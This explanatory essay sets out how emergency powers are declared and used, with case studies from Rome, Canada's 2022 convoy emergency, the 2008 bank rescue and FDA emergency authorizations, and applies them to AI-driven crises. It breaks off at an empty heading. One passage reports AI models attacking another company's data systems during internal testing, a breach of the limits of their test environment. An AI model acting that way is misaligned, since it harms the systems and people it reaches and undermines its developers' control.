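# Emergency powers and crisis governance during rapid AI-driven change

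## What emergency powers are and why rapid AI progress raises the question

An emergency power is a legal power that a government may use only in a crisis. It usually lets the government skip a step that normally limits its actions, such as a vote in parliament, a court hearing or public comment on a new regulation. According to *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive*, an essay from the Miller Center, an institute that studies the US presidency, Congress has passed laws that let a president who declares an emergency summon militias, spend funds, seize private property or control imports and exports in ways that would otherwise be illegal.

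A declared emergency is the government's formal statement that a crisis exists, and it activates emergency powers. Countries give it different names, such as state of emergency, state of siege or martial law. Constitute's *Emergency provisions*, part of an online database of the world's constitutions, compares countries' rules on points such as who can declare an emergency and who has to approve it.

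Most democratic constitutions include some provision for emergency powers. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, lists their purposes as protecting national security and public order, keeping essential services working, and getting relief to the places that need it most. These powers may allow a government to suspend some constitutional rights (usually not all), delay elections, and set aside some of the checks and balances that let legislatures, courts and other bodies block, correct or expose what the executive does.

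Emergency rule can be legitimate. Houlihan and Underwood (2021), in *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, argue that using emergency powers responsibly may be a sign of good governance, and that a state that neglects to protect public health may be failing in its most basic obligations. The worry is what else a government can do while checks on its power are weakened.

The slow version of that worry is called executive aggrandizement. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, describes how elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one by one, through legal channels, so that each change can look like something voters asked for. Unlike a coup, this happens gradually and leaves the executive in place. Sudden seizures of power by elected leaders have become rare. Bermeo counts five in the 1990s and, between 2000 and 2013, only one in a democracy (Niger). Aggrandizement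 has become more common. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control of the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

Those Turkish changes went through a referendum and an ordinary vote in parliament, so aggrandizement does not need an emergency, but emergencies speed it up. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) points to leaps in executive power during the Great Depression and the Second World War in the United States, the Algerian War in France, and the First World War in Britain. In each case the executive grew for other reasons too, but the crisis brought it public support and cooperation from the other branches.

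### The Roman dictatorship

Writers on emergency government often return to the Roman Republic, which had a special office for emergencies, the dictatorship. When a war or revolt was too much for the two consuls who ordinarily headed the government, the Senate could call for a dictator, and a consul would then appoint one. The dictator commanded the state until the job was done or six months had passed, whichever came first.

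Two features provided most of the protection against abuse. The person who gained power in a crisis was not one of the people who decided that the crisis existed, which made it hard for an ambitious man to promote himself by declaring an emergency. The power also expired automatically, so nobody needed the votes or the courage to take it away.

The American founders knew this history. In a passage that Gross quotes, Alexander Hamilton listed the dangers that drove Rome to "the absolute power of a single man", starting with ambitious individuals who wanted to become tyrants. But the dictatorship itself eventually served such men. Its rules had worked as long as powerful Romans were willing to follow them, but Sulla held the office with no time limit from 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

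American law today keeps neither safeguard in its Roman form. The president both declares the emergency and uses the powers. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration lasts one year, but the president can renew it every year. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than forty years.

### The forms in use today

Modern states can draw emergency authority from several sources. One is the constitution, which may set out who can declare an emergency, on what grounds, and what the government may then do. Horváth (2025), in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, compares forty constitutions and finds that some have detailed rules on emergencies while others make little more than a vague reference to them. Detailed rules can also leave out the kind of emergency that occurs. Houlihan and Underwood report that several countries faced COVID-19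 with constitutions that provide for emergencies but do not include a public health crisis among the permitted grounds.

Governments can also use a standing emergency statute, a law that the legislature passed in advance to grant powers for future crises. This is the main American method, because the US Constitution itself arguably gives the president little emergency authority. In 2019 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, counted 123 such statutes. They let the executive act immediately, but legislators wrote them without knowing what the crisis would be. During the pandemic, some countries fell back on old emergency laws that were far too broad.

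Or the legislature can pass a law during the crisis. The best-known American case is the USA PATRIOT Act, which George W. Bush signed on October 26, 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Miller Center essay makes the fair point that this method puts Congress "in the driver's seat", able to fit the powers to the problem or to refuse them. But Houlihan and Underwood found that new pandemic laws were sometimes hurried and badly drafted, and a legislature is unlikely to refuse much six weeks after an attack.

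Some governments use none of these properly. They stretch ordinary laws past their usual meaning, issue decrees that exceed their authority, or act without any legal basis. Houlihan and Underwood treat this as a separate category, and it is the one that most undermines the rule of law.

The pandemic suggests that observers cannot tell which governments to worry about from the legal basis they choose for emergency powers. Governments of every kind leaned slightly towards ordinary health and disaster statutes, and democracies declared constitutional emergencies at a slightly higher rate than non-democracies. Houlihan and Underwood found no clear relationship between how democratic a country was and the legal basis it chose. Its past experience with emergencies, its political situation and its existing laws seem to have mattered more. In democracies, courts and legislatures mostly kept up their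 oversight under both kinds of legal basis. Where those bodies were already weak, the emergency often weakened them further.

### Breaking the law openly

The constitutional and statutory forms both assume that a government in a crisis should find its authority in the law. Oren Gross, writing after September 11, rejected this assumption and sorted the existing positions into two camps. Under what he calls the Business as Usual model, the same rules apply in a crisis as in peacetime. He thinks this is naive or hypocritical, because governments in serious danger do not hold back. Under models of accommodation, the state bends its laws or adds special ones for the emergency. He objects that flexible rules are easy to manipulate and that the changes tend to outlive the crisis.

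His alternative is the "extra-legal measures" model, in which the law stays as strict as before. An official who believes that the nation's safety requires breaking the law may do so, but must then disclose it publicly. The people decide afterwards, directly or through their representatives, how to respond. They might force a resignation, prosecute, impeach, or ratify the act, for example by passing a law that shields the official from liability.

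Gross considers the case of a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and will not say where. He would keep an absolute ban on torture, but he expects the investigators to torture the prisoner anyway and wants them to have to answer for it. If the law instead allowed torture in emergencies, the investigators would run no personal risk, and the permission would still apply in later cases when the bomb was smaller or the police were less sure. Under his model, investigators cannot know in advance whether the public will forgive them, and that uncertainty is supposed to make them hesitate.

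The obvious objection is that this invites officials to break the law and slide towards authoritarian rule. Gross replies that public disclosure and the uncertain verdict are themselves checks. But officials who might go to prison for what they disclose may stay quiet, and then they have broken the law without either check. Ratification also does very little to restrain the executive in countries like those Bermeo describes, where it already controls the legislature and can have its own actions approved. Gross leaves open what counts as "appropriate circumstances". He also limits his argument to violent crises such as wars, rebellions and terrorism, so applying it to a technological upheaval would extend it.

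His account of the problem is more persuasive than his solution. He argues that most thinking about emergency powers depends on an "assumption of separation", the belief that one can tell emergencies apart from normal times and go back to normal afterwards. The American record gives good reason to doubt this assumption. Senators Frank Church and Charles Mathias investigated in the 1970s and found that the country had been in a nearly continuous state of emergency since 1933, with close to 470 pieces of emergency legislation still in force.

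### A century in a decade

The first reason to think AI will strain this body of law further is the pace of change. Governments have already started to treat frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as an urgent matter. In June 2026, for example, the US issued an order against two models from the company Anthropic. Progress would become very fast in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does the work of improving AI.

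In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. They illustrate this by compressing the last hundred years into a decade, which would leave about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb.

Their main argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025, by their estimates, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends meant that the number of AI "researchers" of a fixed quality that the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes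 little to it. Once AI does as much research as humans do, which they thought likely within two decades and quite possible within one, the total starts to multiply.

More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and people working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both, they estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow between 600-fold and 1,000-fold over the decade, or about one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, the computing power used to train new models has stopped growing. Even then, once AI research effort matches the human total, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten million-fold over ten years.

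The conservative scenario does not require AI to speed up its own improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat that as a separate possibility, a "software feedback loop" in which better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Otherwise, progress surges and then fades. They put the odds of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

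A more serious doubt is that research requires more than thinking. Drug trials take time, and laboratories and pilot plants cost money and have to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research needs these things alongside thought, so each addition of AI thinking helps less than the last. To allow for this, they raise the required increase in research effort another tenfold, to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

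That apparently comfortable margin depends on an assumed tenfold allowance that nobody has measured. If experiments are a hard limit, extra thinking beyond some point achieves almost nothing, whether the surplus is a thousandfold or a millionfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI could learn far more from each experiment, replace some experiments with simulations, and eventually run others with robots. They add that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine stood still. This is true, though a century of progress mostly in mathematics and software would look very different from the last one, which included penicillin and the atomic bomb. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. It seems safer to treat it as a possibility serious enough to plan for, with the speed-up uneven and hardest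 to predict where progress requires building or testing physical things.

Even an uneven intelligence explosion would be awkward for emergency law. A six-month dictatorship and a one-year declaration both make sense if crises are short and rare, but an intelligence explosion might cause long and frequent ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to produce a rapid succession of hard-to-reverse decisions, including some about new weapons of mass destruction, while human deliberation speeds up far less than the technology. One emergency could begin before the last had ended, and the underlying cause might persist for a decade with no clear event to mark its end. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list AI-enabled autocracy among the dangers, so a government that dropped checks on its own power in order to cope might bring about something it was meant to prevent.

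So the question is whether a government could act fast enough to handle such a period and still leave in place the institutions that can stop it. The experience of earlier emergencies bears on this at each step that a government goes through. In practice the steps overlap, and public trust matters all the way along, but the rough order is:

1. deciding whether an event calls for emergency powers at all
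2. acting quickly, usually through government agencies
3. relying on private firms for expertise and capacity
4. compelling, seizing or rescuing a firm when cooperation is not enough
5. defending the measures in court
6. submitting to expiry dates, legislative votes and oversight bodies
7. resisting the temptation to use the emergency to stay in power, or giving in to it
8. ending the emergency and giving the powers back
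9. keeping the public's trust and compliance, during the crisis and after it

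## Deciding whether an event calls for emergency powers

A government that may be facing an emergency first has to judge how bad the event could get, how soon, and whether ordinary law is enough to deal with it. Someone must have the authority to make that judgment. If the government does need special powers, it should look for the narrowest one that would work. Legal systems handle these steps very differently, and small changes in legal wording can greatly affect the outcome.

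### How four laws set the threshold

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 covers several kinds of emergency, including the "public order emergency", which is meant for threats to national security. The US National Emergencies Act lets the president activate powers in other statutes by declaring an emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty, lets a state temporarily suspend, or "derogate from", some of its obligations under the treaty, but it grants no powers.

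| | How grave | How near | Is ordinary law enough? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or (from war or terrorism) security | Has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur | Existing law "might be insufficiently effective" | Ministers, if "satisfied" |
| Canada (public order) | Threat to the security of Canada that amounts to a national emergency | Urgent, critical and temporary | No other Canadian law can deal with it effectively | Cabinet, on "reasonable grounds", after consulting the provinces |
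| Covenant, Article 4 | Threat to the life of the nation | A threat that exists now | Only what the situation strictly requires | The state, with a UN committee monitoring |
| US | No test | No test | No test | The president |

The British test is fairly easy to meet. An event threatens human welfare if it may cause any of eight listed harms, from loss of life to disruption of transport, communications or supplies of money, food and fuel, though the threatened damage must be serious. Ministers can act without showing that existing law has failed if checking whether it would work might cause a serious delay. This makes sense in a sudden flood, but it also gives ministers an easy excuse for not checking. The Act restrains ministers more by limiting what the regulations may contain. Regulations must be proportionate, and they cannot conscript anyone, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act.

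Canada's Parliament wanted a strict test for declaring an emergency because the previous law had practically none. Under the War Measures Act, the government's own proclamation was conclusive evidence that an emergency existed. The 1988 replacement requires an objective basis for the cabinet's belief, and legislators added the "no other law" condition in committee after critics said the bill had too few safeguards. Parliament took the definition of "threats to the security of Canada" from the statute that governs CSIS, the country's intelligence service. The relevant part covers activities directed toward or supporting serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological objective.

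Article 4 requires an even graver emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) warns that not every catastrophe qualifies. The committee thinks the limits on movement and assembly that the treaty allows in normal times are generally sufficient, even in a natural disaster or a violent mass demonstration. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984), a non-binding guide to the treaty, adds that the danger must be actual or imminent and affect the whole population. It also says that a government's own view of what the emergency requires should not be conclusive.

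The US National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. Presidents must name the statutes they intend to use, and some of those set their own conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for instance, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Congress can vote to end an emergency, subject to the president's veto. Otherwise, the threshold depends mostly on what the president is willing to declare.

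### Canada tests its threshold

The Canadian definition was first seriously tested in early 2022. On January 28, protesters in hundreds of vehicles converged on Ottawa to oppose COVID-19 rules, including a new vaccination requirement for truckers who crossed the US border. Others blocked border crossings. On February 14 the cabinet declared a public order emergency. It banned assemblies likely to lead to a breach of the peace and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. The measures lasted until February 23.

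The cabinet had alarming information. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) recounts that protesters had brought central Ottawa to a halt and that the city's police chief had said there might not be "a policing solution". At Coutts, on the Alberta border, police had just seized 14 firearms and arrested 11 people, four of whom were charged with conspiracy to murder.

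The cabinet also had warnings. CSIS did not think the protests met its statute's definition of a security threat. The head of the federal police wrote on the day of the declaration that officers had not yet exhausted their existing tools. Most provinces, consulted a few hours beforehand, thought the declaration was unnecessary. The country's top civil servant advised the prime minister that the legal criteria were met, but added that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

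The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after every use. The Public Order Emergency Commission (2023), led by the appeal judge Paul Rouleau, heard 76 witnesses and concluded that the cabinet had met the "very high threshold" for using the Act. But in remarks quoted in CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023), Rouleau said he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and that reasonable, informed people could disagree with him. According to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024), he blamed the crisis on failures of policing and federalism, and 22 of his 56 recommendations were about modernising the Act. *Rouleau's Overreach*, a critique of his report, notes that the government was predictably accused of picking its own judge, and argues that the accusation was unfair but could and should have been avoided.

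In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court reached the opposite result. He had started out leaning towards the government, and he wrote that he might have agreed to the declaration had he taken part in the cabinet's decision. He ruled against it because of the borrowed definition of "threats to the security of Canada". If Parliament had left the phrase undefined, he would have found the threshold met. The definition required evidence of serious violence, and outside Coutts he found mostly speculation. In his view, disabling the electrical grid could count as serious violence against property, but blocking trade at a border crossing could not. He suggested that Parliament might want to reconsider the definition, which it had originally written to restrain an intelligence agency.

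Mosley also thought the government's measures were too broad. They applied across the whole country, although the most stubborn protest was in Ontario and police elsewhere had managed with ordinary law. The account freezes affected spouses and other joint account holders who had nothing to do with the protests, and officials had no fixed standard for deciding whom to target.

The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in January 2026. The most useful part of its decision addresses whether ordinary law was enough. The judges accepted that a cabinet in a crisis cannot be expected to check every statute first. But they thought Ottawa already had plenty of laws and was short of police officers. The emergency measures supplied no more officers, while Ontario could have sent its own. The court said the new powers may well have been convenient, but the Act requires more than that. The court also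 refused to let government lawyers offer reasons that the cabinet had not given at the time.

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22 to hear the government's appeal in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), and the parties have filings due well into 2027.

So the judge who ran the inquiry and the four judges who sat in court have disagreed, even though the parties largely agree on the events. The law's precise wording still left room for judgment, but it gave the courts a standard to enforce, which a looser law might not have. British ministers facing the same blockades would probably have met their own law's threshold easily by pointing to the disruption of transport and supplies.

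### The 2008 rescue law and the case for executive control

The Canadian appeal court ruled almost four years after an emergency that lasted nine days. Delays like this are one reason some legal scholars doubt that courts and legislatures can have much influence in a crisis. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, 2009), the best-known version of this view, compares the American responses to September 11 and to the financial crisis of 2008. Posner and Vermeule argue that a legislature cannot foresee a crisis well enough to write detailed rules in advance, and lacks the speed and information to manage one once it starts, so in practice it can only delegate power to the executive. Courts get involved later and know even less, so they practice judicial deference, accepting the executive's judgment instead of making their own. Posner and Vermeule think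 politics still restrains the executive, and does so more than law.

The 2008 bank rescue is a good test because the executive asked for broad power with little oversight. That September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG under an existing statute, without a vote in Congress. Days later, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page draft bill that would have let him spend up to $700 billion on mortgage-related assets, on terms of his choosing. Under the draft, his decisions could not "be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". The only oversight would have been a report to Congress within three months and another every six months after that.

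Congress did not pass that bill. Negotiators turned it into one of more than a hundred pages, with these main changes:

- The money came in stages. The Treasury got $250 billion at once and $100 billion more if the president certified a need, and Congress could try to block the last $350 billion.
- Courts could again overturn decisions that were arbitrary or unlawful, though the law limited their power to halt the programme with injunctions.
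- A special inspector general and a congressional panel would watch how the Treasury used the money.
- Firms that took part had to accept some limits on executive pay and, in most cases, give the government a chance to share in any recovery.

The House rejected even this version on September 29, by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 777 points that day. The Senate then added a higher limit on deposit insurance and tax breaks. The House passed the amended bill on October 3, and President Bush signed it that afternoon.

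The bill that the House rejected already contained the important restraints on the executive. Congress had secured them over the previous nine days, when the administration needed votes and had to bargain for them. The rejection mostly led to added provisions meant to win votes.

Posner and Vermeule can fairly point out that Paulson got his $700 billion in two weeks. He also got a lot of freedom in spending it, which makes this a very clear example of delegation. The law allowed the Treasury to buy any financial instrument if the secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, considered the purchase necessary for market stability. Less than two weeks after the signing, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead of their bad mortgages. In December, after a rescue for carmakers failed in the Senate, the administration lent them money from the bank fund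 anyway.

Their critics reply that they draw too sharp a line between law and politics. Richard Pildes's *Law and the President* (2012) argues that voters and officials judge a president partly by whether he seems to be obeying the law, so a legal limit can make an action more politically damaging even if no court enforces the limit. The Canadian case also gives the critics some support. A law professor's blog post, Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), concedes that common-law courts have usually deferred to declarations of emergency, and calls the appeal ruling "quite remarkable" for that reason. The professor, who helped one of the challengers and so is not a neutral observer, also notes that the emergency was long over by the time of the ruling.

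Posner and Vermeule's thesis is wrong to say "only". In 2008 Congress delegated a huge amount of power, but it also attached conditions, restored some court review and set up watchdogs, all within a fortnight. The Canadian judges did not defer to the government, but their ruling came too late to unfreeze any bank accounts, so its practical effect will be on the next cabinet that considers declaring an emergency. Both cases suggest that legislatures and courts have little control over the first few days of a crisis and rather more over the terms on which the executive acts. The thesis would look much closer to right for a crisis that was over in a few days.

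### Three AI events

A good threshold should work for dangers its drafters never imagined, so the laws above are not defective merely because none of them mentions AI. Three different events show how far the existing thresholds extend.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked the data systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

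A break-in at one company does not threaten the life of a nation. Article 4 may not matter much here anyway, since the Covenant does not protect property and a government could usually order a model switched off without suspending any Covenant rights. The British test is harder to apply. The Act lists both damage to property and disruption of communications as harms, and an event that has already occurred can qualify. But this incident probably did too little damage, and the main worry is that a similar model will do the same thing to a hospital or a power company. The Act gives no guidance on how many near misses it takes for an emergency to be "about to occur".

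Canada's public order test depends on violence with a political, religious or ideological objective, and a model that strays outside its test environment has no such objective in any ordinary sense. Even an AI system that accidentally took down the electrical grid might therefore fall outside the definition, despite Mosley's example. The government could instead use another part of the Emergencies Act, which covers accidents that endanger life or property, but it would still have to show a national emergency that no other law could deal with.

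An American president could declare an emergency without meeting any definition of one, but would then need a statute that grants a useful power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a poor fit when the threat comes from an American company's model. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that developers are not required to be able to shut down their models, a gap the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is meant to fill. That gap is a good reason to pass a law, but whether it also justifies emergency powers depends on how soon another incident is likely, and a single case gives little basis for estimating that.

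Suppose a company's own tests show that its next model, due for release in a week, can carry out severe cyberattacks. The harm is not yet imminent, because somebody still has to misuse the model. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state may not suspend rights "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". This is a sensible rule against governments that invent threats, but it works badly if the company is about to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy. No government can recall the weights once they are published, so one that waits until an attack is imminent will be too late to keep the model from attackers.

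British ministers could probably act, since their legal test covers events that "may cause" harm, but the Act doesn't set how likely the misuse must be. Canadian judges would look for compelling and credible information, and good results from testing the model might qualify. But those results would show what the model can do, and the public order test is about what people are doing or supporting.

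The question of whether ordinary law is enough has already come up. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public for a time. Congressman Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch bill, complained that it had done so "awkwardly". Under a Canadian-style rule, a government could not declare an emergency if another law worked, even awkwardly. Such a rule may push officials to stretch ordinary statutes, the practice that Houlihan and Underwood found most damaging to the rule of law. The Commerce Department's order was at least narrow in one respect, because it affected only two models.

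**Slow mass job loss.** Suppose AI removes a few per cent of jobs every year for a decade. The total harm could be larger than in either of the other cases, but this case fits the tests worst. The Siracusa Principles state that economic difficulties alone cannot justify suspending rights. The Canadian courts refused to treat economic damage as violence, and a national emergency in Canada must be "of a temporary nature", which permanent job loss is not. Britain's list of harms doesn't include unemployment, though it does include homelessness and illness, which mass unemployment can cause. The larger obstacle there is the urgency requirement, because a legislature that can see a problem coming for years has time to pass ordinary laws about it.

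Slow trends are hard to classify because they can have sudden consequences, such as a run on the banks or riots in a region that has lost its main employer. These consequences might qualify as emergencies even though their cause does not, and the powers would then be aimed at the banks or the rioters while the job losses continued. It is also unclear when a legislature that has had years to act, and has not, has run out of time. A president could avoid these questions by declaring unemployment a national emergency, but he would still need a statute that grants powers to do something about jobs.

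## Acting quickly through agencies: skipped comment periods, emergency authorizations and letters to single firms

Agencies carry out most emergency measures, but their ordinary procedures are slow. Some of that slowness is waste, but much of it comes from steps that let outsiders catch mistakes or abuses. American agencies can skip some of these steps by issuing a regulation before hearing from the public, allowing the use of a medical product before the evidence is complete, or restricting one company by private letter.

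### Regulations without prior comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency that wants to make a binding regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider them, and publish a final version with an explanation at least 30 days before it takes effect. The good-cause exception lets the agency skip the proposal and comments if it has good cause to find them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The regulation must include that finding and a brief statement of the reasons.

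The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), a legal guide for members of Congress, explains how courts have read those words. "Unnecessary" covers minor technical changes and cases where the agency has no choice about what to do. The other two grounds overlap, and agencies mostly use them for urgent threats. An agency that claims good cause can also skip the 60-day delay that gives Congress time to review a major rule, and some required analyses of the effects on small businesses and state governments.

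Most agencies that use the exception issue an interim final rule, which binds people as soon as it is published, and promise to consider comments afterwards. For uncontroversial changes, they may use a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless somebody objects.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that agencies published about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them (GAO 2012). A major rule is typically one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found 128 such rules out of 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, or about 11%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the newer count includes only interim and direct final rules. Interim final rules alone fell less, from roughly 15% of major rules to roughly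 10%.

In the newer figures, agencies issued no more than ten of these rules a year before and after the pandemic, but 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. Only 18 of the 55 rules that responded to COVID-19 (33%) included an estimate of economic effects, compared with 93% of interim rules before the pandemic. Most of the gap comes from 30 rules for a single small-business loan programme, which Congress had told the agency to set up without waiting for comments.

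The word "interim" is misleading because agencies often don't follow these rules with a final version. GAO reviewed 116 interim rules and found that agencies invited comments after issuing 115 of them and received comments on 109. But agencies had not issued final versions of 64, more than half. When they did issue a final version, they nearly always discussed the comments.

### What courts will accept as good cause

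Judges are supposed to keep the exception to comment requirements narrow. According to the Congressional Research Service, they usually want specific evidence that waiting would cause harm, and they are sceptical when an agency's own delay created the rush. An appeals court accepted emergency safety rules for Hawaiian helicopter tours after seven fatal accidents in nine months. The Supreme Court accepted a 2021 vaccination requirement for health workers, although the agency had taken two months to prepare it. But in 2012 another court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency skip comments to save a manufacturer money, because nearly every regulation imposes costs on someone.

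During the oil crisis of the 1970s, energy officials imposed price controls without notice because they thought an announcement would make sellers raise prices at once or hold back oil. The court agreed. Years later, officials argued that advance notice of stricter permits would make developers hurry to build environmentally damaging projects. Judges rejected this for lack of evidence, reasoning that companies can change prices quickly but need a long time to plan and build a project. These cases could matter for AI because a company can publish a model's weights in hours. If an agency proposed a ban on publishing weights and then spent three months collecting comments, companies might rush to publish before the ban took effect. A court could well find this closer to the price controls than to the construction projects, though it would still want evidence that a rush was likely.

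If an agency skips public comment without good cause, a court can strike the rule down. The agency can often avoid this by taking comments and issuing a final rule before the judges decide. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) concludes that an administration can win this way "simply by acting". In July 2025 the EPA issued an interim rule that postponed emission standards for steel plants, and it replaced that rule with a final one in December. A federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule in July 2026. Even if the agency had lacked good cause, the judges wrote, "we could provide no meaningful relief for that alleged defect". The postponement had applied for five months without prior comment, and no court decided whether the urgency was real.

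They object more to the use of the exception since 2025 to repeal or delay regulations. In an April 2025 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without public comment where the exception allows it. He argued that keeping an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest. That would be hard to dispute if a court had found the regulation unlawful, but under the memorandum an agency can decide this by itself. A federal appeals court held in 1982 that the public should be able to comment on whether a regulation is defective.

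Few agencies have relied on the memorandum's theory so far. More have used the exception to postpone deadlines. The EPA, for example, thought companies could not comply in time with emission standards for coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking, so in July 2025 it delayed the standards without first taking public comment. That autumn it decided that the companies faced no significant immediate difficulty and withdrew the delay. In November the president exempted the same plants for two years, saying that the deadlines were impossible to meet. The government had changed its position twice in five months on whether the plants could comply, a factual question that comments from the plants and their neighbours might have settled.

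It is less clear that agencies are skipping comment periods more often than they used to. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31% of final rules in the administration's first six months had no notice and comment. GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010 were higher, for both major and minor rules. Earlier administrations also used the exception to delay their predecessors' regulations. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled for several states that had challenged a Biden-era direct final rule on gas stoves and other cooking appliances. But the White House's general policy of using an emergency procedure when there is no emergency is new.

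### Medicines before full approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only on "substantial evidence" that it works, which usually means well-controlled clinical trials. These can take years. An emergency use authorization lets doctors use a medical product before full approval. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorizations. The FDA can then authorize a product if it finds that:

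- the disease or condition is serious or life-threatening
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the available scientific evidence, that the product "may be effective"
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks
- no adequate approved alternative is available

"May be effective" is a far lower standard than "substantial evidence". It requires no particular number of trials or patients, so laboratory results and a few case reports could be enough. The statute also leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, so courts can review little. But the FDA must publish its reasons and review each authorization periodically. It can revoke an authorization if the product no longer meets the criteria or if public safety requires it.

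The FDA used this power differently for two products in 2020. In March, doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19. Hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, had inhibited the virus in laboratory cells, and a French study of 36 patients, who were not randomly assigned to treatment, had reported good results. President Trump was publicly promoting the drug. On March 28 the FDA authorized it and a related drug, chloroquine, for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. BARDA, a federal agency that develops treatments for emergencies, had requested the authorization. Its director at the time, Rick Bright, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pressed for wide access to the drugs.

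Better evidence arrived quickly. In April the FDA warned of dangerous heart rhythms in some patients taking the drugs. On June 5 RECOVERY, a large British randomized trial, reported that 25.7% of 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, against 23.5% of 3,132 patients on usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result made a worthwhile benefit unlikely. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days, because it was no longer reasonable to believe that the drugs might work.

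The revocation procedure succeeded in a way, but the authorization itself did little to reveal the mistake. A doctor who gives a drug outside a trial has no comparison group, so treating thousands of patients that way may show almost nothing about whether it works. The FDA could correct itself in June because British researchers had been randomizing patients since March.

For the first COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for much more than the statute required. It expected large randomized trials, and in October 2020 it told manufacturers it wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose. This made authorization before the November election practically impossible. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their vaccine on more than 43,000 volunteers, about half of whom received a placebo. Among those with no earlier infection, eight vaccinated people caught COVID-19, compared with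 162 in the placebo group, an effectiveness of about 95%. Pfizer applied on November 20. Outside experts debated the data in a public meeting on December 10 and voted 17 to 4 for authorization, with one abstention. The FDA authorized the vaccine the next day, and Moderna's a week later. Full approval of the Pfizer vaccine followed in August 2021, after the agency had longer follow-up data and finished reviewing manufacturing.

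The same statutory criteria thus allowed one decision based on laboratory work and a handful of patients, and another based on one of the larger vaccine trials ever run. The difference came from standards that FDA officials set for themselves, not from the law, and officials under more pressure could set lower ones. The vaccine decision also shows that an agency can skip months of procedure and still keep the parts most likely to expose an error, such as the placebo group and the public debate among experts.

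Agencies can also suspend an existing requirement with a waiver. In April 2020 the US health department temporarily loosened a range of Medicare and Medicaid rules, and Medicare began to pay for dozens more services by video. GAO reports that the department cited the public health emergency as good cause for not taking public comment first. Whether a waiver is harmless or dangerous depends on what the suspended requirement protected against. Limits on remote appointments, for example, had made some kinds of fraud harder.

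### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

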